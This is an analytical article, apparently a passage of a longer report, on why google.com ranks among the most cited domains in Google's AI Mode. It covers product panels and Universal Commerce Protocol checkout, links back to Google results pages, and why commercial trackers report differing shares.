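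Google's *Introduction to Product structured data* says that its shopping knowledge panel, which shows product details and a list of sellers, uses product identifiers, but it doesn't give the full matching rules. Handmade goods, vintage items and many store brands have no trade number, so Google must either match them some other way or show them with a single seller. If a product has a trade number, retailers that omit it may lose visibility, and Google may reject products listed with the wrong number.

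### From a question to a shop

Suppose a shopper asks AI Mode which iPhone Duo cases work with MagSafe. AI Mode runs several searches and names four cases, each with a card. According to cloro, shopping cards in AI Mode show only a headline price and a link to Google's product viewer, which contains the sellers' links. If the answer also lists six web pages in the side panel, a tracker records ten citations. Four go to google.com, a citation share of 40%.

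AI Mode cites the shops that sell the four cases only if one of the six web pages is theirs. To collect the shops' links, a cloro customer has to send a second request within five minutes to retrieve the offers inside the viewer. A tracker that counts only the links in the answer therefore misses the offers, which are one click away.

Rijo (2026), in *Google Search product panels gain Add to cart and Buy now buttons*, describes a panel for one such phone case, though on an ordinary results page. Under "All stores", it showed an offer from the seller Casely for $59.50, reduced from $70 by a 15% discount code. The case was in stock, with free delivery, 30-day returns and a rating of 4.6 out of 5. Further down, a "What to know" section summarised the product and listed pros and cons from reviews.

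Panels inside AI Mode have similar contents. PPC Land documented one for a Gap product at $29, with a $5 delivery fee, an estimated delivery date and a store rating based on 1,413 reviews. Gap appeared twice, first as a sponsored store and then under "All stores" at the same price. The panels have also had a "What to know" section, at least in testing. According to a disclaimer reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode What To Know Section* (2025), the section's text came from user reviews and web sources.

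The shopper in the example reaches a retailer's website only after opening the panel, and can now use the panel's buttons to buy without visiting that site. In Casely's panel, "Visit site" was the largest button, with "Add to cart" and "Buy now" below it. The cart is Universal Cart, which holds products from different retailers. Southern (2026), in *Google's Universal Cart Is Live*, reported in October that shoppers can pay in the cart or transfer their items to the store's site.

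| What the shopper does in the panel | Where the shopper pays | When the shopper sees the retailer's site |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks "Visit site" | Retailer's site | Right after the panel |
| Adds to cart, then transfers the items | Retailer's site | At checkout |
| Adds to cart, then pays there | Google | Not during the purchase |
| Clicks "Buy now" | Google | Not during the purchase |

In June 2026, Search Engine Roundtable reported a Google test in which clicking a product in Shopping results opened the retailer's site instead of a product panel.

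### A test with holiday shopping questions

The best outside count of product links in AI Mode comes from late 2025, months before the period Profound studied. For *What's The Impact of Google's AI Changes on Holiday Shopping?*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive collected 90,000 gift-related prompts from a keyword tool. It ran them through AI Mode, AI Overviews and the Gemini app, and used tracking software to record the answers and their citations.

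Google Shopping product pages were AI Mode's most cited source, at 8% of citations, but they made up less than 0.25% in AI Overviews and Gemini. Only 11.9% of the 45,136 cited domains appeared in all three services, and Reddit was the only site in the top five of each.

Seer Interactive concluded that AI Mode was trying to keep users within Google's ecosystem, but the count doesn't establish a motive. AI Mode may have attached a Google link to each product it named, while Gemini had fewer products to link because it mostly offered gift ideas before any specific recommendations. The tracking software might also have recorded product cards differently in the three services.

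The 8% applies only to gift questions. A question such as "what gift should i get my dad" calls for a list of products, and few everyday questions do, so the share across all questions was probably much lower. Seer Interactive reported only one round of results, so its test doesn't show whether the share was growing. But in that test, AI Mode was already linking heavily to Google's product pages before Google announced the checkout system that Profound connects with the panels.

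### The Universal Commerce Protocol

That system is the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that Google developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart and announced on 11 January 2026. It sets out how AI agents (software that carries out tasks for a user) exchange information with shops and payment companies.

Handa and Gupta (2026) explain in *Under the Hood*, a Google engineering post, that without a shared standard like the protocol, each shop has to build a separate connection to each AI service. Ten shops and four services could need 40 connections, whereas each of the 14 companies can adopt a shared standard once. The protocol covers product discovery, checkout, discounts, delivery and order management. It doesn't set prices or determine which products a shop sells.

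For a purchase inside AI Mode, the steps described in Google's documents run roughly as follows:

1. The retailer marks eligible products in its data with an attribute called native_commerce, without which no "Buy" button appears. It also publishes a file on its website that lists the functions and payment methods it supports.
2. When a shopper presses the button, Google's software asks the retailer's server to open a checkout and sends it the product, the quantity and the buyer's details.
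3. The retailer's server checks the stock and the delivery address, then returns the total. If the item has sold out, Google shows the shopper an error message.
4. The shopper accepts the retailer's terms and pays with Google Pay, using the card and address saved in Google Wallet.
5. The retailer's payment provider processes the payment.

Handa and Gupta demonstrate the exchange with an imaginary flower shop. Their agent reads the shop's file, opens a checkout for a $35 bouquet of roses and applies a discount code, and the server returns a new total of $31.50.

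The retailer remains the seller of record, the company that legally makes the sale. Google tells retailers that their own terms apply, as on their own website, and that they keep the customer's information. Google also keeps a copy of the order data until the user asks to have it deleted.

Google's "agentic checkout" has a similar name to UCP but is a separate feature that buys on a retailer's website on the customer's behalf. In a UCP purchase, the checkout takes place on Google.

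Checkout in AI Mode began in the US in February 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Launches UCP-Powered Checkout* (2026) reported that it covered products from Etsy and Wayfair, with Shopify, Target and Walmart to follow. *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada* (Osmundson, 2026) reported an expansion to Canadian shoppers in November.

Google's wording leaves the current list of countries unclear. On 1 December, *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India* (Schwartz, 2026) quoted a revised help page that mentions retailers in the US, Australia and India in one sentence and adds eligible merchants in Canada and the UK in another. The US is the only country where the service has clearly been running for most of the year, and retailers there still have to qualify. Universal Cart launched only in the US. *Google launches Universal Cart in the US*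 (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google listed Canada, Australia and the UK in its plans, but not the European Union.

### Whether the panels are an early sign of UCP

Profound calls the product panels an "early look" at UCP and expects shopping to move towards purchases made without clicking through to a retailer. But Search Engine Journal's *Google Is AI Mode’s No. 2 Cited Domain, Data Shows* points out that Profound doesn't confirm that the panels in its data were enabled for checkout. A panel with a "Buy" button and one without could each count as a google.com citation.

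The timing gives some reason for doubt. Clicking a product in AI Mode already opened a panel in September 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Product Listings Tests AI-Generated Product Summaries* (2025). Seer Interactive's test also came before UCP, so Google could evidently show product panels, and link to them often, without it.

Few retailers could have used UCP checkout during Profound's study, which ran from 15 April to 30 June. On 20 May, Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026) said that checkout would expand to Canada and Australia "in the coming months". Most of the panels Profound counted therefore probably had no checkout.

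Google also says that adopting UCP checkout doesn't affect how it ranks a retailer's offers. Even if that's true, Google could have made AI Mode show more panels of every kind to prepare for selling through them.

Profound could test its suggestion by opening a sample of panels from April and from June and counting the "Buy" buttons. The case for a link would be stronger if panels grew fastest for products from participating retailers, or faster in the US than in countries without checkout, such as Germany. Equal growth in the US and those countries would count against it. Panels could also grow faster for participating retailers because a shop that can connect its server to Google's probably also maintains a better product feed.

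Profound's suggestion has held up better as a forecast. By late October, Google had put "Add to cart" and "Buy now" buttons in the product panels of ordinary US search results, so the panels have become a place to buy things. But the buttons arrived more than three months after Profound's study ended, so they don't explain why panel citations rose in the spring.

### The case for and against the panels

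When a panel lists several sellers, shoppers can compare total prices and return periods without opening a page for each. In the Gap example, the shopper could see the $5 delivery fee, which added 17% to the price, before visiting the store. Manufacturers can benefit too, even if they sell nothing directly. Evan Kirkpatrick of Tinuiti said in a Search Engine Land article that the biggest benefit of product panels for manufacturers was that they were free and large, especially on phones.

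Retailers also supply much of the information in the panels. Search Engine Journal argues that because shops influence this data directly, trying to appear in the panels is more manageable than making changes across a whole website. Shops do directly influence the data on prices, stock and delivery, but they have less control over the "What to know" text and none over a competitor's lower price in the same list.

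The main objection to product panels is that shoppers see the retailer's own page later, or never. On that page, the retailer can explain how a coat fits, suggest a matching scarf and invite the visitor to join a mailing list. The panel leaves less room for this and shows the shop's offer beside rivals' offers, sometimes below a sponsored one. The order of offers matters most to shops that compete on price. The European Commission examined a related issue in its case over Google's comparison-shopping service.

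Being the seller of record helps a retailer keep its relationship with buyers, but does less to help it learn about shoppers who don't buy. Rijo reports that retailers can't see what shoppers have saved in Universal Cart until the shoppers transfer the items to the store. On its own site, a retailer might respond to an abandoned basket with a reminder or a discount. Even after a sale, Google's rules make the retailer responsible for meeting the usual consent requirements before it sends marketing. Google plans to let shoppers agree to marketing messages during checkout, but has not yet added the option.

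## Links back to Google's own results pages

A third kind of google.com citation opens another Google search. For example, if someone asks AI Mode for crime films set in Marseille, the link on a film's title may run a Google search for that title instead of opening a review. Unlike the two kinds of card, the results page mostly offers links to other sites for the user to choose from.

### From the answer to an outside page

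In AI Mode, the new results appear next to the answer. Search Engine Land's *Google’s AI Mode is citing Google more than any other site* describes a mini search results panel that turns the citation into another search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests Links In Recipe AI Overviews* (2026) includes screenshots of a more elaborate version, which Tom Critchlow posted on LinkedIn in February 2026. Clicking a recipe idea in AI Mode loaded a cross between a results page and a knowledge panel (Google's box of facts about a subject), with an AI Overview at the top. Adam Gallagher of the recipe site Inspired Taste couldn't reproduce the test and found it awkward, but preferred it to an answer with no links.

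An ordinary link takes the user to an outside page in one click, while a results-page link takes at least two, one to open the results and one to choose a page. If the user clicks another results-page link in the AI Overview at the top of the panel, the minimum rises to three. Some people won't reach an outside page, because the overview may already tell them what they wanted to know.

However, the panel may list several outside pages, while a direct link leads to only one. A count by domain still records only google.com.

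On desktop, AI Mode can stay on screen even when a link leads directly to an outside site. Since April, Google's Chrome browser has opened such pages on the right and kept AI Mode on the left, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's AI Mode Now Opens Links In Split View On Desktop* (2026).

### How the links began in AI Overviews

Google first put links to its own results pages in AI Overviews. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews caught linking back to its own search results* reported a test in March 2025, and on 10 April Google confirmed that the links were an official feature, in English in the US. Search Engine Land's *Google officially rolls out links in AI Overviews* explains that underlined words in an overview's text then started a new Google search, while small link icons opened a side panel with links to publishers and other outside sites. One overview had 31 links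 to Google's own results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Official* (2025).

SE Ranking measured how common the links were on 15 April, five days after the confirmation. It ran 100,013 keywords from five US locations and collected 141,507 AI Overviews (Postol, 2025, *AI Overviews Research*). Of these, 61,437 (43.42%) linked to Google's ordinary results, usually with four to six links each. The share varied little by location, from 43.11% in Washington, DC, to 43.75% in Houston. Google.com received about 14 times as many links as YouTube, the second most linked site.

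The keywords were the same in all five locations, so the 141,507 overviews come from fewer than about 30,000 questions, repeated in each location. The sample is still large, and the close agreement between locations suggests that the links didn't depend much on where the user was.

The 43% is a share of answers, while Google's 17% in AI Mode is a share of citations, so the two can't be compared directly. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Cites Itself More Often, With More Organic Links* does compare them and calls the 17% lower. If four out of ten answers each have ten links, five of them to Google, and the other six answers each have ten outside links, Google appears in 40% of the answers but receives 20% of the citations.

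Google said it had added the links to AI Overviews to "help people more easily explore topics and discover relevant websites". It had noticed that people often typed a term from an overview into a new search, a step the link saves them. The company compared the feature to "People also search for", its long-standing list of related searches, and said that people in its tests found the links helpful. It also said that its systems prioritize outside websites when they have high confidence that those sites will help. Google gave this explanation before similar links became common in AI Mode.

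### SE Ranking's February 2026 study

SE Ranking found no links to results pages in AI Mode in June 2025, when nearly all google.com links went to Business Profiles. By 12 February 2026, results pages had become the main destination for those links. *Is Google stealing your clicks in AI Mode?* (Deda, March 2026) covers AI Mode's answers to 68,313 keywords in 20 subject areas. The answers contained 1,321,398 citations, about 19 per keyword.

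Google.com came first with 17.42% of the citations, more than YouTube, Facebook, Reddit, Amazon, Indeed and Zillow combined. The table breaks that share down by destination. The last two columns are calculated from Deda's percentages.

| Destination | Share of google.com links | Approximate number of links | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google results pages | 59% | 135,800 | 10.3% |
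| Business Profiles | 36.1% | 83,100 | 6.3% |
| Google Support | 1.7% | 3,900 | 0.3% |
| Google Flights | 0.1% | 230 | 0.02% |
| Other Google pages | 3.1% | 7,100 | 0.5% |

That is about two results-page links per keyword. Google.com's share was 5.7% in June 2025, and results-page links account for almost nine-tenths of the increase since then. That fraction is approximate because the two studies used different keywords.

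Search Engine Land reported the earlier figure as 5.7% of AI Mode answers, but it was a share of citations.

The shares varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Google.com's share of citations |
|---|---|
| Travel | 53.18% |
| Entertainment and hobbies | 48.74% |
| Real estate | 30.54% |
| Insurance | 6.48% |
| Finance | 5.13% |

Google.com ranked first in 19 of the 20 subjects, including finance, where its share was only about one in twenty. The exception was careers and jobs, where AI Mode cited the job site Indeed 3.1 times as often as Google and also cited LinkedIn often.

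Deda doesn't split each subject's Google links by destination. Travel and property questions probably bring up many business cards, as in Profound's data. Business cards are a less likely explanation for the links in entertainment and hobbies. But answers about films or games name many titles, and AI Mode could link each one to a Google search, as it did with the recipe ideas in Critchlow's screenshots. If so, results-page links may be especially common in that subject.

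Search Engine Journal concludes that Google's links mattered mainly to local businesses when almost all of them went to Business Profiles, but that links to results pages can appear in answers about almost anything. Both Search Engine Journal and Deda take these links as a sign that ranking well in ordinary search still matters, since those rankings fill the panel. That's reasonable for visibility, but neither has data on how many people choose a site from the panel.

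The 59% may include some product panels, because their addresses start the same way as those of results pages and Deda's breakdown has no category for them. SE Ranking could check by opening a sample of the links. The company sells a tracker for AI Mode and recommends it in the study, so, like Profound, it benefits when businesses worry about these changes.

### Helping people explore, or showing them more ads

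Google's explanation is convincing for some of these links. Someone who finds an unfamiliar herb in a recipe may well look it up next. A results page also suits a film title, because people may want different things, such as the cast or where to watch it, and a single outside link might not cover both.

An overview with 31 such links is harder to defend as a way to save people typing. Zyppy's *How AI Overviews Shift Traffic From Publishers to Google*, a critical article from a search marketing company, gives another example. Its author asked Google whether Milwaukee, a maker of power tools, offers a lifetime warranty. The overview had four inserted links, including one on "Hand Tools" and one on "Warranty Process". The links led to mostly irrelevant results, including a full page of battery ads, and none opened an official page about Milwaukee's warranty.

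A company's own page is the obvious place to send someone who asks about its warranty, and Google had said that it favoured outside sites in such cases. The example shows that its systems don't always do so, but it is only one search, and Zyppy warns that the results change daily.

The rival explanation is that Google wants people to see more ads. Barry Schwartz argued in Search Engine Roundtable that Google hadn't found a good way to make money from AI Overviews, so it was sending people to results pages more likely to carry search ads. Schwartz offered this as an opinion and said twice that it could be wrong. Deda makes a similar argument about AI Mode, that people who stay with Google see more sponsored content.

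Google can earn money from extra searches, which gives it a motive for the links but doesn't show that the motive explains them. Search Engine Journal's *Google Links To Itself* offers some evidence, citing the marketing agency Momentic's finding that people view ten Google pages per visit. The article interprets this as ten clicks before they go to another website, but someone can open an outside page, come back and keep searching within one visit. Momentic's accompanying traffic figures are also from March 2025, when Google was still testing the links, so they provide little evidence of the links' effect.

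The subject shares are weak evidence against the advertising explanation. Advertisers pay some of their highest prices per click in insurance and finance, so a system designed to send people towards ads would have good reason to add results-page links there, yet google.com's shares in those two subjects were small. The evidence is weak because travel also attracts a lot of advertising and had the highest share. The shares also include Business Profiles, and Google may be more cautious about what it links to in financial answers.

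A better test would compare results-page links with each keyword's ad price. SE Ranking already has the data for this. Its *AI Mode now shows ads on nearly 1 in 3 commercial queries* groups keywords by cost per click and finds that expensive ones are twice as likely to bring up an ad in AI Mode.

Those ads also weaken Schwartz's argument as applied to AI Mode, because Google doesn't need to send people to a results page to show them an ad if the answer already has one. In SE Ranking's test, 71.1% of the keywords that produced ads produced two together, though a results page still has room for more.

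Google's testing doesn't settle the question either, because the company gave no figures and people can find a link helpful even if Google added it to sell ads. *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, September 2026) reports on a study of more than 1,000 users that found people disliked AI Mode, but they were judging the whole feature rather than these links.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Saving people a search explains why Google would link a term at all, but not why the link should go to a results page when a good outside page exists. In those cases, the commercial benefit to Google is a fair reason for suspicion. Google could reduce that suspicion by publishing what people do after opening the panel, including how often they click an outside result, an ad or nothing.

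### Whether the links were still common in late 2026

Google was still linking heavily to its own pages in the second half of 2026, but it isn't clear how many of those links opened results pages. No tracker appears to have repeated SE Ranking's breakdown for AI Mode since February. The spring growth that Profound reported came mostly from cards, but results-page links could have stayed at their February level.

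Ong's November ranking doesn't separate the types of link, but it does show that AI Mode cited 1,537,289 different google.com pages, nearly three times as many as for the second-placed site. A large number of links to either results pages or business cards could produce that total, because each search and each business has its own URL.

Reports from September show that AI Overviews still linked to Google, sometimes to a new destination. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overview Links Taking You To AI Mode Over Web Pages*, found normal-looking links at the bottom of overviews that opened AI Mode with a follow-up question. Readers who clicked one got another generated answer, whereas the 2025 links had opened a results page. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Have More Links, But Not All Reach The Web*, also found that several link displays in overviews led to different kinds of destination.

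On 15 October, Google announced clearer links and more context about sources in AI Mode and AI Overviews (Budaraju, 2026, *More ways to connect with the web from Search*). *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links* (Li, 2026) describes the update as part of Google's continuing work to make links more prominent. The update may have helped outside sites, but it didn't necessarily change which pages the links lead to.

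Over a weekend around the start of November, Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Only Shows Links To Google Flights*, asked AI Mode for flight information and found that every link in its answers went to Google Flights. These links open Google's fare-comparison service rather than a results page. In SE Ranking's February data, Google Flights had received only about 230 of more than 1.3 million citations, though few of the 68,313 keywords may have been about flights.

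## Why different trackers rank google.com differently

Links to Google Flights, results pages and both kinds of card all count towards google.com when a tracker ranks AI Mode's sources by domain. Even so, trackers have ranked google.com anywhere from first to fifth.

Like SE Ranking and Profound, the German search analytics company SISTRIX publishes these rankings. It released one for the US in July 2025. *Top domains in the new AI Mode (USA)* describes the results, and PPC Land gives the percentages. PPC Land also reported SISTRIX's ranking for Germany that October.

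Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software, updates its ranking every month. Storyboard18's *AI Mode's top 100 sources revealed* (2025) covers an early edition, from September 2025, and BloggersPassion's *Top 100 Most Cited Domains in AI Mode* (2026) appears to reproduce its counts. The July 2026 figures come from SEO Day's *Top 50 citation sources in Google AI Mode 2026* (2026), and the November figures come from Ong.

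| Date | Tracker and report | Questions | What the share divides by | Rank | google.com's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | SE Ranking, Khromova | 10,000 US keywords | All citations | 1 | 5.7% |
| July 2025 | SISTRIX, PPC Land | 10,000 US keywords | Unclear | 2 | 7.41% |
| September 2025 | Ahrefs, BloggersPassion | 5.5 million queries | Top 50 sites' citations | 5 | About 6–8% (calculated) |
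| October 2025 | SISTRIX, PPC Land | Millions of answers in Germany | Answers | 2 | 31.69% |
| February 2026 | SE Ranking, Deda | 68,313 keywords | All citations | 1 | 17.42% |
| June 2026 | Profound | Undisclosed prompts | All citations | 2 | Not published |
| July 2026 | Ahrefs, SEO Day | Over 3 million US queries | Top 50 sites' citations | 4 | 7.1% |
| November 2026 | Ahrefs, Ong | Broad set of US queries | Top sites' citations | 1 | 23.4% |

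The dates explain some of the disagreement, since in Ahrefs's data alone, google.com rose from fourth in July to first in November. Trackers also divide their counts by different totals, which explains much of the spread in the shares. This doesn't affect the ranks, because each tracker divides every domain's count by the same total. The remaining differences in rank must come from the questions, the links that the software counts, or the way it groups addresses.

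### The same questions, three times in one day

SE Ranking's June 2025 study measured how much its own results varied by running the same keywords three times on 20 June. AI Mode answered 9,451 of the keywords in all three runs. The main results come from a run without a Google login.

In that run, answers had 12.6 links on average. More than four-fifths had 6 to 20, and one had 58. Google.com received 6,971 links, about three times as many as the job site Indeed, which came second with 2,202. Wikipedia, Reddit and YouTube followed with 1,600 to 2,000 each.

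Only 9.2% of addresses appeared in all three runs, while google.com's share stayed between 5.5% and 5.7%. Domains overlapped only slightly more, at 14.7%, and just six keywords produced the same addresses each time. Each run cited about 22,000 domains, and more than 8,300 of them appeared in neither of the other runs. But the other leading sites were as steady as google.com, with Indeed's share between 1.7% and 1.8% and Wikipedia's at 1.6%. The top five changed in only one run, when YouTube slipped to sixth.

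Both results can be true because many addresses belong to one domain. Suppose a question about plumbers brings up cards for firms A, B and C in one run and for C, D and E in the next. Only one of the five addresses appears both times, but google.com gets three citations in each run. Across thousands of keywords, the remaining variation mostly cancels out.

SISTRIX's *AI Citation drift*, a longer study, found similar turnover. It followed 82,619 prompts in AI Mode, AI Overviews and ChatGPT from December 2025 to April 2026. In AI Mode, 56% of the domains in an average answer were new each week. About 86% of the prompts had a stable core of one to five domains, and 89% of the other domains changed weekly. YouTube was part of the core much more often than news sites.

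SISTRIX calls this drift, a term that suggests AI Mode's choices change over time, but much of it may be the variation anyone would see by asking the same question twice. Khromova found that two runs on the same day shared about 27% of their domains, apparently measured as a fraction of all domains in either run. By that measure, SISTRIX's US answers overlap by about 30% from one week to the next. The comparison is rough because the keywords and dates differ, but waiting a week seems to change the domains little more than repeating the search immediately.

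### How the choice of questions changes the result

Nearly all the google.com links in June 2025 were business profiles, and they came from only 902 answers. Google.com's share would have been about 0.1% without those links, and about 11% if there had been twice as many and the total had stayed the same. If the keywords had produced fewer than three in ten of those profile links, Indeed would have ranked first instead. One tracker could therefore have ranked google.com first on the same day that another left it out of the top ten, depending on how many local questions each included.

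SISTRIX compiled its July 2025 list within two weeks of SE Ranking's, and both used 10,000 US keywords, but the two sets of keywords differed. Wikipedia had nearly seven times YouTube's share in SISTRIX's data but only 1.2 times in SE Ranking's. SISTRIX's leading sites also included the fan encyclopedia Fandom, IMDb and Britannica, while SE Ranking's included Indeed and the personal finance site NerdWallet. SISTRIX apparently used more keywords about reference topics, and SE Ranking more about jobs and money.

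Country probably matters less for how often the sources change. SISTRIX found weekly turnover between 54% and 59% in all six countries it studied. The length of the source list varied more, from 11.8 domains per answer in Spain to 16.1 in the US, so one google.com link would usually make up a larger share of the list in Spain.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how location, device and login affect AI Overviews. The researchers sent 100 queries from New Jersey and Texas and scored the overlap between results from 0 to 1. Two runs with the same settings scored 0.66. Changing the city lowered the score only to 0.64, but switching between a phone and a desktop lowered it to 0.55. Results from an author's signed-in laptop matched automated results about as closely as two automated runs matched each other. This supports the trackers' general approach,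 but nobody has published the same check for AI Mode. The closest is Khromova's finding that logged-in and logged-out accounts gave similar results.

### Which links and addresses count

Two trackers can get different counts from identical answers if they read different parts of the page. In SE Ranking's June 2025 data, google.com had only 138 links outside the text, or about 0.1% of all links. A tracker that read only the block of sources beside the answer would have missed almost every link to Google.

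A tracker also has to decide which addresses belong to Google. Ahrefs' September 2025 edition apparently listed hosts separately, so support.google.com, the company's help site, had its own place in the ranking. Google's official blog came third, ahead of Reddit, but its address is blog.google, which isn't part of google.com. The table uses counts from BloggersPassion to show what happens when a tracker combines these addresses.

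| What counts as Google | Citations | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| www.google.com only | 568,774 | 5 |
| Also support.google.com | 647,831 | 3 |
| Also blog.google | 1,249,666 | 1 |
| Also YouTube | 2,211,604 | 1 |

The second row is the fairest count for google.com as a domain. The last row is better for measuring how often AI Mode links to sites that Google owns. Anyone who compares a ranking of domains with a ranking of hosts could mistake a difference in how citations are grouped for a change in AI Mode.

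This matters less for SE Ranking's two studies. The June 2025 figure is for www.google.com, while the February 2026 figure includes Google Support, but those help pages account for only about 0.3 of the 17.42 percentage points. Deda says adding YouTube would raise Google's February share to about 20%.

### What the percentages divide by

SISTRIX's figures for Germany are much higher than the others, with YouTube at 40.08% and google.com at 31.69%. They make sense as shares of answers, because one answer can cite several sites. PPC Land describes them as shares of citations, which can't total more than 100%, but adding Wikipedia's 17.83% and Amazon's 13.92% brings the top four to 103.5%. SISTRIX also counts by answer in its guide to AI Mode, where it reports that almost 30% of responses include a YouTube link.

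A domain's share of answers is usually much larger than its share of citations. German answers in SISTRIX's later study cited 13.5 domains on average. If google.com appeared in 31.69% of such answers and counted once in each, it would make up about 2.3% of the domains cited. Its share of links could be higher, because an answer can contain several google.com links.

The US figure from July 2025, 7.41%, is harder to interpret because neither SISTRIX nor PPC Land makes the unit clear. If it is a share of citations, it is higher than the 5.7% that SE Ranking found in June. If it is a share of answers, it is lower than SE Ranking's equivalent, since business profile links alone appeared in 9.2% of answers.

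Ahrefs uses a third method. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Google AI Overviews (November 2026)* (2026), the companion to Ahrefs' AI Mode ranking, defines a site's "mention share" as its percentage of the citations that went to the top 50 sites. Google.com's share of all citations is its mention share multiplied by the top 50's share of the total, which Ahrefs doesn't give for AI Mode.

The closest measured figure is for AI Overviews, where *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the 50 most cited hosts received 48.3% of citations. The table applies that percentage and some alternatives to Ahrefs' AI Mode figures.

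| If the top 50 sites received | July's 7.1% would be | November's 23.4% would be |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of all citations | 2.1% | 7.0% |
| 40% | 2.8% | 9.4% |
| 48.3% | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 14.0% |

So although the November figure of 23.4% is higher than SE Ranking's 17.42% from February, it probably represents a smaller share of all AI Mode citations. The two shares would be equal only if the top 50 sites received about 74% of those citations.

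Ahrefs' figures are still useful for following google.com over time. According to Ong, google.com's citations rose 53% in a month, moving it from third place to first. The monthly changes imply that its October share was about 16%. The top three were close together that month, so a change in rank didn't require a large lead. Twelve of the 50 sites were new in November, but together they held only about 4% of the citations, so changes in the list barely affected the total used to calculate shares.

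### Product panels or results pages

The shared google.com/search? address also makes it hard to compare the companies' categories. Profound labels such links as product panels, while Deda classified most Google links as results pages, so at least one company may have miscategorized some of them.

This can't explain the difference in rank, because google.com gets the citation under either label. But if many of the links Profound counted were really results pages, shopping contributed less to google.com's rise than Profound says, and Google's links to its own search results contributed more.

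SE Ranking's conclusion would hold even if nearly two-fifths of the links it classed as results pages were product panels, because results pages would still outnumber business profiles. Profound's text doesn't give the size of either subpath, so a similar estimate isn't possible for its data.

Both companies could also be right. They collected their data months apart, and AI Mode might have replaced many results-page links with product panels in between. Publishing the full URLs from both periods would let others check this.

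The labels in tracking software can be ambiguous. SISTRIX's *AI Search*, a guide to the company's software, includes an example for bmw.com in which the most cited source is labelled "Google Products", with 10,708 mentions. The guide doesn't explain whether the label means products for sale or Google's own services.

### A 17% share in February and a low one in April

The trackers disagree most about early 2026. SE Ranking measured google.com's share at 17.42% on 12 February, but the 8.4-fold rise that Profound reported implies a share below 6% on 15 April. The share may really have fallen, the trackers may have used different questions, or the software may have changed which links it recognised.

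If google.com's share really fell, it must have dropped by at least two-thirds in nine weeks, just before Profound saw it rise again. This could have happened if Google withdrew one type of link and then introduced another, but none of the trackers' reports describes such a large change.

Ahrefs' data provide a partial check. The counts in BloggersPassion imply that google.com had between 6.3% and 7.9% of the top 50's citations in September 2025. The range reflects uncertainty about the sites near the bottom of the list. In July 2026, three weeks after Profound's study ended, google.com had 7.1% of the top 50's citations. Its share of all citations must have been lower, so google.com's share in Ahrefs' data was less than half its February share in SE Ranking's data, even after the rise that Profound reported.

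Google.com's share in Ahrefs' data was about the same in July as ten months earlier, although SE Ranking and Profound both reported large increases in overlapping periods. Ahrefs changed its query set between the two dates, and the share could also have fallen and recovered in that time. But the simpler explanation is that Ahrefs' questions or software consistently pick up fewer Google links than SE Ranking's do. If Profound's also pick up fewer than SE Ranking's, the February and April figures can be explained without a fall in Google.com's share of AI Mode citations.

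Differences in the questions trackers ask could explain part of the gap. Deda gives google.com its lowest share in finance, at 5.13%, and shares of around 50% in travel and entertainment. If a tracker got 5% of its citations from subjects like travel and 95% from subjects like finance, google.com's share would be about 7%. That is still too high to match Profound's April data, which evidently included plenty of questions about hotels and restaurants.

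The wording of the questions might matter as much as the subject. AI Mode is unlikely to show a map or a product in response to a question about a software company's reputation, and Profound's software generates many prompts requesting an evaluation of a named brand. These prompts could push google.com's share below the average for any of SE Ranking's subjects, but nobody outside Profound can measure the effect without seeing its prompts.

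A difference in the software could produce a gap of any size. In the June 2025 data, a tracker that missed the links inside the text would have put google.com at 0.1% instead of 5.7%. That fits the possibility, raised earlier, that Profound's software missed many Google links in April and recognised them by June. SE Ranking could have overcounted if it included links that Profound leaves out, such as those that open a panel of search results.

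The evidence is good enough to reject a different mix of subjects as the whole explanation. It can't separate the effect of Profound's prompts from that of its software, or completely rule out a real fall. Differences in both prompts and link counting seem the most likely explanation, because they would also explain why Ahrefs' figures are low.

Three tests could settle the matter:

- Profound could run its current software on the answers it stored in April. If google.com's share in those answers went up, at least part of the reported rise would be due to the software.
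- SE Ranking could put its 68,313 keywords to AI Mode again, using the same counting rules as in February.
- SISTRIX could publish google.com's weekly share from the data behind its drift study. The study ran from 17 December to 8 April, so a large fall after February should show up in it.

The first test matters most for Profound's finding, because a software change would reduce the 8.4-fold rise, while a difference in prompts would only limit the kinds of question to which the rise applies.

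### Commercial trackers and academic audits

Every ranking in the comparison comes from a company that sells AI search monitoring. Ahrefs promotes its Brand Radar tool in its article and says an AI agent rewrites the article each month. SISTRIX promotes its software in its guide to AI Mode.

This commercial interest can affect how a company presents a number. Deda, for example, describes google.com's 17.42% as nearly one in five citations, though it is closer to one in six. But a shared interest in dramatic results doesn't explain why the companies disagree. SISTRIX even played down its July 2025 findings, concluding that AI Mode "doesn't completely turn the search world upside down."

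Academic researchers have less reason to exaggerate, and two teams have published large audits along with their data and code. Both studied AI Overviews rather than AI Mode, so their findings are limited evidence of google.com's rank in AI Mode. SISTRIX found that, for the same prompt, only 17% of the domains cited by either feature appeared in both.

Grossman and colleagues collected answers to 11,500 queries on 7 and 8 December 2025. For each query, they compared the sources in the AI Overview, the ordinary results and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's chatbot models. AI Overviews and ordinary results shared only 18% of their sources on average, and AI Overviews and Gemini shared 11%. The overlap was especially low for shopping keywords.

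They also found that AI Overviews cited google.com and youtube.com significantly more often than ordinary results did. The comparison is fair for YouTube, because both lists could include its videos, but less clearly so for google.com. Ordinary search usually shows Google's own maps and product listings in separate boxes, so google.com has little chance to appear among the numbered results. An AI Overview that links to the same map would count as favouring Google more, even though both pages display Google's content.

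Websites that block Google-Extended, a setting for whether Gemini can use their content, were also less likely to appear in AI Overviews than in ordinary results. Google says the setting doesn't affect AI Overviews. The finding is a correlation, and sites that block Google-Extended may differ from other sites in ways the researchers' controls didn't capture.

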